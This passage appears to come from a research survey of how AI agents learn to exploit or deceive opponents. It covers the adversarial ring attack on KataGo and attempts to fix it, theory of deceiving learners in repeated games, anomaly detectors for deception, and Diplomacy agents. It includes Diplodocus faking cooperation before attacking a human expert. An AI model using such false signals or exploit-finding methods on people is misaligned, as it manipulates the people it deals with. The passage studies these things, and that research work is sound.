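KataGo uses a network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

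### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary on only its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. This differs from self-play, where both sides learn. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary's network started out random and would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo. So the researchers first trained it against an early, weaker version, switched to stronger ones as its win rate rose, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

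Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules that KataGo used, an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it. KataGo, playing without search, passed while the adversary's stones were still scattered through its territory. The adversary then passed too and won on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 135 points, but the adversary's next move ended the game with KataGo losing by an average of 86.

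Wang and colleagues fixed this with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it exploits a fault that is much harder to fix.

### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that can't avoid capture is "dead", and players often leave it on the board.

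A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that a good player would normally consider dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined in a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring in turn. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It didn't, and the adversary captured the ring and won. In such games KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

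The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, and these are its results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 84%. Searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. More search helps because KataGo detects the capture earlier, but the adversary partly compensated by setting longer traps. In games the adversary won, KataGo's last chance to escape came on average 8.4 moves before the capture with heavier search and 6.4 moves before it with lighter search. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost but could still have won at that point, it chose a losing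 move every time.

Researchers tested whether the ring itself was the problem by changing one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed. This barely affected the score and did not change the best move or the safety of any group, but it dramatically changed KataGo's evaluation. A few parts of the network responded strongly to whether the ring was closed, and later training on ring positions changed those parts.

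The cause of the network's error is less certain. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network evaluates a group's safety with a local rule that fails on large rings. Such rings are rare in normal play, so self-play would have done little to correct the rule.

### People and other programs

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

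This test put the adversary at a slight disadvantage, because its search modeled people as KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some older versions of KataGo. But no one trained an adversary against people, so these results don't rule out a different strategy that exploits a human weakness.

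With no further training, the adversary did better against other programs than a novice would. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both playing at a superhuman level. A program with a random network would almost never beat any of these targets, so the share of its gain that the adversary kept is roughly its win rate against the new program divided by its win rate against KataGo. That share is about 6–8% for Leela Zero and about 4–5% for ELF OpenGo, depending on the KataGo setting used for comparison.

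The adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted its new opponents' moves. These low figures therefore don't mean that the other programs evaluate rings much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

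So people can use the exploit even though it doesn't work on them. They can understand the idea behind it and adapt it, but it depends on a weakness in the target.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated program, and it then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

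Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others:

- **Training on ring positions.** This was Wu's method, which had continued for about a year by the December 2023 version and 1.4 years by the May 2024 one.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against a frozen adversary and the rest were self-play.
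- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It learned only from its own self-play and reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the adversaries' win rates by the number of visits the defender used, with a dash where no result was listed.

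| Defended program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Ring, final adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

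The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

Each defence worked well against attacks that the program had trained on. With 256 visits, each version in the arms race learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. But slightly changing the ring's shape, or changing the stones inside it, was enough to beat the program again. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these variants about equally easy to handle, and that an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time. The arms race also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original version beat the final one in 66% of games.

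Attacks came to require more computing power, and heavy search stopped some of the new adversaries. Even so, every adversary in the table that succeeded against KataGo needed at most 26% of the computing power spent on its target.

*ResTNet* (2024) suggests a partial remedy, a Go network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It reports that this network significantly reduced the ring attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust but still vulnerable.

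*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method for training adversaries in games that aren't zero-sum. In a cooperative game, an adversary trained only to lower its partner's score can sabotage the game, which reveals nothing about the partner's weaknesses. Adversaries trained with the paper's method avoid such sabotage and found weaknesses in fixed agents. Some forms of training with the method also produced more robust agents. The experiments used small games, including the cooking game Overcooked, so they don't show whether the method would repair a program like KataGo.

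### Why success against many programs can mislead

The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had never trained against a transformer. Convolution therefore can't fully explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that only faces an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

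People have used the ring attack successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, FineArt and the transformer. The programs come from different developers and one has a different kind of network, but they probably all learned in much the same way, so these wins don't show that the attack works on every strong Go player. Most human players learned differently and can see that the ring is in danger.

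Success against many AI opponents therefore doesn't by itself predict success against people. We would learn little from adding a seventh program trained by self-play, more from testing a target that learned in another way, and most from testing people.

### An earlier experiment with simulated bodies

The method of training against a frozen target goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). Its targets were simulated robots with small networks, far less capable than KataGo, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But one of its tests shows how to check whether an adversary wins because of what its target sees.

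In one contest, a humanoid runner tried to cross a line and a blocker tried to stop it. Both had learned through self-play, and the blocker won 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the same runner, which was no longer learning, for less than 3% of the time steps used to train the runner. The new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

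They then hid the blocker from the runner by showing the runner a fixed, typical starting position instead of the blocker's real one. The runner now beat the contorted blocker 99% of the time, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against the runner rose from 47% to 78%. So the contorted blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain its success, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

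This test alone can't separate an exploit from belief manipulation, because a poker bluff would also fail against a target that couldn't see the bet. But a blocker lying on the ground is evidence that the way is clear, and a runner acting on that evidence would have run past. I think the blocker exploited the runner without deceiving it, as with the blind spot in the card game at the start.

### Is misjudging a ring the same as being deceived?

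Both players in Go can see every stone, so the adversary doesn't send a false signal about a hidden fact or withhold a true one. The board contains all the information needed to detect that the ring is in danger. One could therefore call KataGo's error a misjudgement and say that the case has no bearing on deception.

I think this objection is partly right. KataGo forms something like a false belief, because its network rates a lost position as won. Ignoring the ring is reasonable given that estimate, and the mistake benefits the adversary. This meets a loose reading of Chen and colleagues' conditions for deception, at least when the adversary judges the position more accurately than KataGo does. It resembles the mixed case described earlier, in which an agent changes a target's beliefs by exploiting a quirk in how the target forms them.

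A person can check the danger of the ring attack by looking at the board, but a person facing a poker bluff has to infer the hidden cards from the bet, however carefully they think. People's resistance to the ring attack is therefore poor evidence that they would resist bluffing, and the poker matches already show that bluffs learned in self-play can work on people. The Go results show that an exploit can work on many programs and fail on people, but we can't infer from them how often learned deception about hidden facts will do the same.

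### Frozen and learning opponents

The adversary also played against a frozen target, so any trick that worked once would keep working. In self-play, as in the poker training described earlier, a copy of the agent that keeps losing to a trick tends to learn to resist it. The adversary is therefore a poor model of an agent trained in self-play, which probably relies less on the flaws of one opponent.

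Training against a learning opponent doesn't remove every weakness, though. KataGo did so throughout its original training and was still vulnerable to the ring attack, presumably because neither copy tried it often enough for the other to learn a defence. The arms race made KataGo face the attack, but new versions of it still worked. The two sides took turns learning, however, so this doesn't show what would happen if both learned continuously.

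Self-play therefore tends to remove a deceptive agent's tricks if a copy can learn to resist them. A blind spot that neither copy discovers can survive, but then the agent won't have learned to exploit it in others. The Go results are therefore better evidence of how a self-play program can be fooled than of how it would fool someone else. The adversary more closely resembles an agent trained against a fixed model of human choice, because in both cases the opponent can't learn to resist.

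## Repeated games: deceiving a target whose way of learning is known

The Go adversary won by exploiting a flaw in how KataGo evaluates a board. A deceiver can also exploit how a target learns. If the target bases its expectations on the deceiver's past actions, a deceiver who knows how those expectations form can choose actions that create a false one. This manipulates the target's beliefs, but it may still fail on a target that learns differently.

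### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails and reveal their choices simultaneously. Suppose the deceiver wins a point when the coins differ and loses a point when they match. The target counts how often the deceiver has shown each side, expects the more common one and plays it. When the counts are equal, the target plays heads.

The deceiver can beat this target by showing whichever side it has shown less often, or tails when the counts are equal. In round 1 the target plays heads and the deceiver shows tails. In round 2 the target has seen one tail and expects another, but the deceiver shows heads. The counts are now equal again, so the pattern repeats and the deceiver wins every round.

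Only half of these wins come from what the target believes. In odd-numbered rounds the counts are equal, so the target has no reason to expect one side over the other, and the deceiver wins because it knows how the target breaks ties. Against a target that flips a coin on ties, the deceiver would average zero in those rounds but still win the even-numbered ones.

An untrained player who picks sides at random averages zero against every target, so the share of gain retained is easy to work out:

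| Target | Deceiver's average points per round | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the commoner side, plays heads on ties | +1 | (original target) |
| Expects the commoner side, flips a coin on ties | +0.5 | 50% |
| Flips a coin every round | 0 | 0% |
| Expects the deceiver's tactic | −1 | −100% |

The last target itself plays the rarer side, or tails when the counts are tied, so it matches the deceiver every time. Like the first target, it forms beliefs from evidence, but it draws the opposite conclusion from the same counts.

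### How much deception can gain

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study "count-based" targets, whose behaviour depends only on how often the deceiver has taken each action, not on the order. They concentrate on a target that plays whatever would have earned it the most against the deceiver's past actions. This is the right choice against someone who picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. They define deception as causing someone to believe something untrue, and here the target wrongly believes that past play predicts future play. One of their examples is the pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money.

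They measure the gain from deception against honest play, which they define as announcing a fixed set of probabilities and then following them. The "deception bonus" is how much more the best sequence of actions earns than the best announced strategy. By this standard a balanced poker bluff isn't deceptive, because the bettor could announce how often it bluffs and lose nothing.

The size of the bonus depends heavily on the game. In one variant of matching pennies, the target can also sit out a round for a tiny payment. It sits out when the counts are equal, except in the first round, and loses when they are unequal. The deceiver therefore earns about half a point per round, while the best announced strategy earns nothing. Adding a prize to the game can make the bonus as large as one likes. In another game there is no bonus, because the target has one action that is best whatever the deceiver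 does, so changing its beliefs doesn't change its choice.

Sometimes the deceiver has to give up points first. In one of the games, it can earn 1 point every round by repeating its better action. If it instead spends every other round on an action that earns nothing, the target switches to a reply that lets the deceiver collect a larger prize in the next round. With a prize of 10, the deceiver averages 5 points per round. The preparation can also take thousands of rounds. In a game where the deceiver has five actions, only one of the target's moves gives the deceiver any points, and the target first makes that move in round 12,901 at the earliest.

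Ahmadi and colleagues also generated 500 random games for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where they drew the two players' payoffs independently. They suggest that deception is worth less when the players can cooperate. The bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the target did not become harder to deceive as the game went on.

### Targets that hedge

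A count-based target of this kind commits completely to its best guess. A more cautious learner makes an action more likely as its past results improve, but doesn't abandon the alternatives all at once. Researchers judge such learners by their regret, which is how much more they would have earned by playing the single best action throughout. For a "no-regret" learner, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero in a long game, whatever the other player does. The counting target in matching pennies isn't a no-regret learner, because it loses every round even though playing heads throughout would have broken even.

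Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a deceiver facing a no-regret target in a zero-sum game can average no more than roughly what an equilibrium strategy would guarantee, which is zero in matching pennies. The target earns almost as much as it would from the best single reply to the deceiver's overall mix of actions, whatever order the deceiver plays them in. Against that reply, no mix earns the deceiver more than the equilibrium average. The deceiver can still gain a little while the target is learning, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, show that the target's regret limits this gain.

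So the large bonuses in random zero-sum games depended on the target not hedging. Against a no-regret target, the bonus per round would shrink towards zero in a long game.

In games where one player's gain isn't the other's loss, hedging may not protect a learner from deception. Many common no-regret learners are "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Deng and colleagues found games in which a single deceptive strategy earns more against every mean-based learner, whatever its formula, than the best announced strategy would.

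A stricter kind of learner prevents this by making sure, for each action, that it would have gained almost nothing by switching to some other action in all the rounds where it chose that one. Deng and colleagues proved that in a long game against such a learner, no deceiver can do appreciably better than the best announced strategy. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved the converse, that any learner without this property can be exploited in some game. But they construct that game for the particular learner, so the result doesn't mean that one tactic works on all learners that lack the property.

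Finding the best deceptive sequence can be very hard even when the deceiver knows the target's learning rule. Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method that is practical when the deceiver has few actions. They also prove that guaranteeing even a fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works for every game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a related result for a broad class of mean-based learners in games that aren't zero-sum. These results don't rule out useful deception, because a deceiver can profit without finding the best sequence.

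The deceiver may not need to know the exact rule either. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a method for a deceiver that knows only that the target follows one of a list of count-based rules. The deceiver tries the action sequence suited to each rule and increasingly favours those that earn more. In a long game, it earns at least about half the best possible payoff. The method assumes that the target has a short memory and that the deceiver can take a "blank" action to clear it.

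### Reasoning about the other player's beliefs

A count-based target doesn't infer why the deceiver chose its actions. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated players that do, at different depths of mentalising, meaning the number of layers in a player's beliefs about what others believe. The simplest players, at depth −1, don't model the other player's reasoning. A player at depth 0 assumes the other is at depth −1 and infers what it wants or knows from its actions. A player at depth 1 assumes the other is at depth 0 and predicts what it will infer. Deeper players likewise assume the other is one level below them. No player can correctly interpret anyone who reasons more deeply than it does.

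One of their simulations uses a zero-sum game with 12 rounds. The computer picks game 1 or game 2 for all 12 rounds, and only the row player knows which. In each round the row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses a column. They see each other's choices but learn their scores only at the end. The table shows the row player's points, which the column player loses.

| Row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
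|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, a row player at depth −1 assumes that all columns are equally likely, so it prefers the top row, which averages 2 points, to the bottom row, which averages 0.67. A column player at depth 0 sees the row player choose top, infers that they are playing game 1, and picks the middle column, where it loses nothing.

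A row player at depth 1 predicts this inference and starts with bottom, as a simple player would in game 2. The column player infers game 2 and picks left, which would be safe in game 2 but loses 4 points in game 1. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 of a possible 8 points per round.

A column player at depth 2 expects the bluff. When it sees the row player choose bottom, it correctly infers game 1 and chooses the right-hand column, winning 2 points per round. As in matching pennies, whether the tactic wins or loses depends on how the opponent reasons.

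Reasoning more deeply isn't always safer. In matching pennies, the target that expects the rarer side loses almost every round to someone who shows heads every time. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) describes a similar problem in other simulations. When a buyer feigned interest in the item it liked less, a seller that reasoned more deeply learned to give less weight to the buyer's behaviour. But players that reasoned very deeply could also harm themselves by reading intentions into random or harmless behaviour.

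### A target that notices something is wrong

Alon and colleagues' main simulation uses the ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and otherwise neither gets anything.

The receiver is at depth 0 and believes that the sender is one of three simple types. One type makes random offers. The other two value only what they keep above a threshold, either 0.1 or 0.5, and raise their offers when the receiver refuses. The receiver should refuse low offers from these two types to get better ones, but it should accept any offer from a random sender because refusing is pointless.

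A sender at depth 1 exploits this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two threshold types would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low offers don't rule that type out, and the receiver keeps accepting. A random sender would offer 0.5 per round on average. Alon and colleagues put the deceived receiver's payoff at 0.1.

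They then gave the receiver an anomaly detector with two checks, which it applies to each type of sender it knows:

- **Pattern.** The detector compresses the list of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and compares the result with 200 simulated lists. A list that repeats the same low offer compresses more than a typical random list.
- **Payoff.** The detector compares what the receiver has earned so far with what it would usually have earned from that type.

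If no type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every remaining offer. Refusing costs both players money, but the sender knows how the detector works and tries not to set it off. In the simulations, the sender still posed as random but made more varied offers and couldn't keep all of them low. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The detector doesn't rely on a description of how the deception works, so it could catch tactics that nobody has described in advance. But it can also greatly reduce the receiver's payoff. Against the sender with the 0.1 threshold, the best setting doubled that payoff, but some settings cut it by more than half. Against the sender with the 0.5 threshold, most settings ended the game early and left both players worse off. The detector also flagged genuinely random senders as deceivers. Even with loose settings,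 the receiver's average payoff against them fell from 0.5 to about 0.4, and with strict settings a false alarm was almost certain.

These simulations are better evidence of how such deception works than of how common it is. Alon and colleagues' definition requires the deceiver to reason more deeply than the target. Their deceiver also had an accurate simulation of the target, which an agent trained by self-play lacks when it meets a new target.

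### Carrying knowledge of an opponent into a new game

People can learn an opponent's depth of reasoning and use it in games where they have never met that opponent. *Transfer of learned opponent models in repeated games* had people play several games against the same computer opponent. In the first experiment, 52 people played 50 rounds each of three games:

1. Rock-paper-scissors.
2. Fire-water-grass, which has the same rules with new names: water beats fire, grass beats water and fire beats grass.
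3. A numbers game, in which each player picks a number from 1 to 5 and wins by being exactly one above the other, with 1 beating 5.

Each person faced an opponent that used one of two strategies. The simpler opponent predicted that the person would repeat their last choice, and played whatever beat it. The deeper opponent predicted that the person would use the simpler strategy, and played whatever beat the resulting choice. Both chose at random in 10% of rounds.

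Someone facing the simpler opponent could learn a rule such as "play scissors after rock", which doesn't help in a game with fire, water and grass. Or they could learn that the opponent expects them to repeat themselves. After playing fire, they would then expect the opponent to play water and would choose grass, even in the first few rounds of the new game.

In a second experiment, 50 other people each played both opponents in turn, and a penalty shootout replaced the numbers game. The table shows their average score per round (wins minus losses) in rounds 2 to 6, before they had much time to learn a new game. Guessing would average zero.

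| Experiment | Rock-paper-scissors | Fire-water-grass | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Second, first opponent faced | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Second, other opponent | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The scores of 0.06 and 0.07 are statistically indistinguishable from zero, as expected before people knew the opponent, and all the others are reliably above zero. In fire-water-grass, a person who predicted the opponent perfectly would average 0.9, because wins and losses against the opponent's random moves cancel out. People in the first experiment therefore began that game at about a quarter of the maximum average score.

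Everyone played the games in the same order, so general practice may explain part of the improvement. Some people may also have used a shortcut. In the first two games, a player can usually beat the deeper opponent by copying its last move, without thinking about what it expects. This shortcut fails in the numbers game, where the winning choice is three above the opponent's last number.

Over whole games, a model in which players repeat rewarded actions fitted most people best. In the early rounds of new games, a model in which players infer the opponent's depth of reasoning usually fitted better. People seem to have started by using what they knew about the opponent, then switched to simpler habits once they had enough experience of the game.

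These experiments kept the opponents and changed the game, so they don't test whether deception an agent learned against copies of itself works on people in the same game. They also measured exploitation of an opponent's predictions, which needn't involve deception. But they give an example of knowledge about a target that transfers between games. A person who knows how an opponent forms expectations can use that knowledge wherever the opponent forms them in the same way.

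### How far a tactic reaches

How widely a belief manipulation works therefore depends on how many targets share the inference habit it relies on. Showing the less common side in matching pennies works on targets that expect the more common one. Deng and colleagues' strategy works on every mean-based learner in suitable games. Posing as a random sender works on a receiver that believes random senders are possible and doesn't check whether their offers are suspiciously low.

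In self-play, an agent learns to exploit the habits of its own copies. Training tends to remove habits that lose, such as counting the opponent's past moves in matching pennies, but sensible ones survive, such as treating a large poker bet as some evidence of a strong hand. People probably share these sensible habits, so tactics that rely on them should also work on people.

The hardest cases are habits that copies of an agent share because of their particular training, such as private conventions about what a message means. An experimenter can look for these habits by asking new targets what they expect after each signal, before they choose how to respond. If people don't draw the conclusion that the copies drew, the tactic doesn't carry over to them, even if the agent manipulates its copies' beliefs very well.

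## Diplomacy and bargaining: playing and talking with people after self-play

In bargaining and in games that reward alliances, unlike in two-player poker and Go, two players can both gain by working together, usually in any of several ways. Copies of an agent may settle on a way that people don't use, which is one source of the private conventions described earlier.

### Why bargaining has many equilibria

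Suppose two players split 10 coins in a single round of the ultimatum game from the previous section, where a refusal leaves both with nothing. If the receiver refuses anything below 5, the sender does best by offering 5, and the receiver does best by accepting it. Neither gains by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same argument works for a minimum of 1, 3 or 8, so almost every division of the coins has its own equilibrium.

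When a sender proposes how to split 10 coins and a receiver accepts or refuses, self-play tends to settle on the lowest offers. A receiver that refuses 1 coin earns nothing, and one that accepts earns 1, so the algorithm reinforces accepting. The sender then learns that it can offer 1 and keep 9. People often refuse such offers because they find them unfair, even though they lose the coin.

Suppose copies of the agent accept any offer of at least 1 coin, while people refuse anything below 3. An untrained sender picks an offer from 1 to 9 at random, and the trained sender always offers 1. Against copies, the untrained sender keeps 5 coins on average and the trained one keeps 9, so training added 4. Against people, the untrained sender keeps 3.1 coins on average and the trained one keeps nothing, so training reduced its take by 3.1. The share of gain retained is −3.1 / 4, or about −78%.

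This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium strategy carries the same minimax guarantee.

### Diplomacy without talking

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each running a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, everyone writes orders for their units in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. In a draw, a player's score is the square of the number of centres it holds, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equally good players therefore average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

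The scores always add up to 100%, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five. To attack a third player, one ally usually moves and the other supports the move. It may not matter which ally moves, but the support order has to match the move exactly. If each ally expects to support the other, nobody attacks. Either arrangement is stable among players who share it, but fails with a player who expects the other one.

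In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA on no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and can signal only through their orders. DORA's networks started random and learned entirely from self-play. On each turn, the agent picked promising orders for every player, computed an approximate equilibrium among them, and trained its networks on the result.

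They first trained DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top players of this version, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Like KataGo, it still had large weaknesses. An agent they trained against a frozen copy of DORA beat it 90.5% of the time.

They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and placed one agent among six copies of another. Two of the other agents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 of these games in *No Press Diplomacy*, and SearchBot adds a short look-ahead to networks like DipNet.

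| Agent playing alone | Its six opponents | Score of the lone agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

Agents that learned from people score almost nothing among copies of DORA, so weak tactics can't explain this pattern. In the cross-play test in the last two rows, DORA also does badly among agents from other runs of exactly the same training. Each run seems to have settled on its own conventions. Some skill did carry over, since DORA scored more than an equal share against six DipNets, but SearchBot scored 49.4% alone against the same opponents.

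The opponents in these tests were programs that imitate people. DORA played against real people the following year, in a tournament that the same group describes in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In 50 games, each against six people, its average score was 13%, slightly below an equal one-seventh share, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA therefore played like a mediocre human, although the two-player version had decisively beaten experts.

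Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent had played them. One thought that DORA misjudged what people would do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. In one game it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another noticed that DORA attacked too many players at once and failed to account for them turning against it. These mistakes resemble that of the sender who offers 1 coin and expects the receiver to take it.

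### Staying close to human play

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted an agent that could improve through self-play without drifting away from human conventions. They began with a network that imitates human games and penalised the agent for straying from it. In their method, player i tries to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, meaning the probability that it gives to each possible set of orders, and u is the score it expects from that strategy given what the others do. The model of human play is τ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

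D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The sum runs over all possible actions a. D is zero when the player acts exactly like the human model, and it grows as the player chooses actions that people rarely choose. λ sets how much weight D gets. The strategy that maximises U makes each action's probability proportional to τ(a) exp(u(a) / λ), which is the human probability multiplied by a factor that increases with the action's score.

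Suppose people in some position make a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold move is worth 10 percentage points more. The player makes the bold move 11% of the time when λ is 1, 23% of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. However small λ is, the player never makes a move that has zero probability under the human model.

Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as having a range of λ values. It therefore predicts that they will play roughly as people do, but with fewer blunders than a pure imitation would make. After the opening turn, it chooses its own orders with a λ of only 0.0001, so it departs from human habits whenever doing so improves its expected result.

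In the tournament, 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent. Players knew that one of the seven was an AI but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Two versions of Diplodocus took part, along with DORA and an agent called BRBot, which had trained only against the model of human play.

| Agent | Trained against | Average score | Rank among 43 |
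|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Itself, with a stronger penalty | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Itself, with a weaker penalty | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | A model of human play | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Itself, with no penalty | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could easily be chance, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. No untrained agent took part, so we don't know how much of the gain from training was retained. Still, DORA and Diplodocus both learned by self-play with similar networks, so the penalty is the most likely reason for most of the gap between them.

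### Signals that people can read

Players can mislead one another without talking. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy agents, about a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. Then it built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, with no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together, began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched what he calls a crippling attack.

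This looks like a textbook false signal, and it worked on an expert the agent had never trained against. It worked because Zijlstra and Diplodocus shared the human convention that pointless support means friendship. DORA might have found some other signal that meant friendship to its copies, and Zijlstra would have missed it.

It is less clear whether Diplodocus meant to betray him. One of the expert reviewers thought that Diplodocus-Low reassessed its alliances every turn. If so, it may have supported Zijlstra while an alliance was its best option and attacked once he had given it a better one. His belief that Italy wanted to work with him would then have been true when he formed it, and the episode would not meet Chen and colleagues' third condition for deception, that the target's belief differs from the sender's. We can't tell from this anecdote, and nobody has counted how often Diplodocus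 behaved this way.

BRBot's signals were less convincing. One reviewer said it hyperactively offered cooperation to every other player, which amounts to offering it to no one, especially when the player making the offers still attacks when it can. BRBot may have picked up this habit because it trained against a fixed imitation of people, which couldn't learn to discount offers that didn't lead to cooperation. No experiment has tested this explanation.

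### Cicero: the tactics and the talk

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. Cicero, another Meta agent, does this in English. For *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) entered Cicero in an online league without telling its opponents that it was an AI. Its average score over 40 games was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game and second of the 19 who played at least five.

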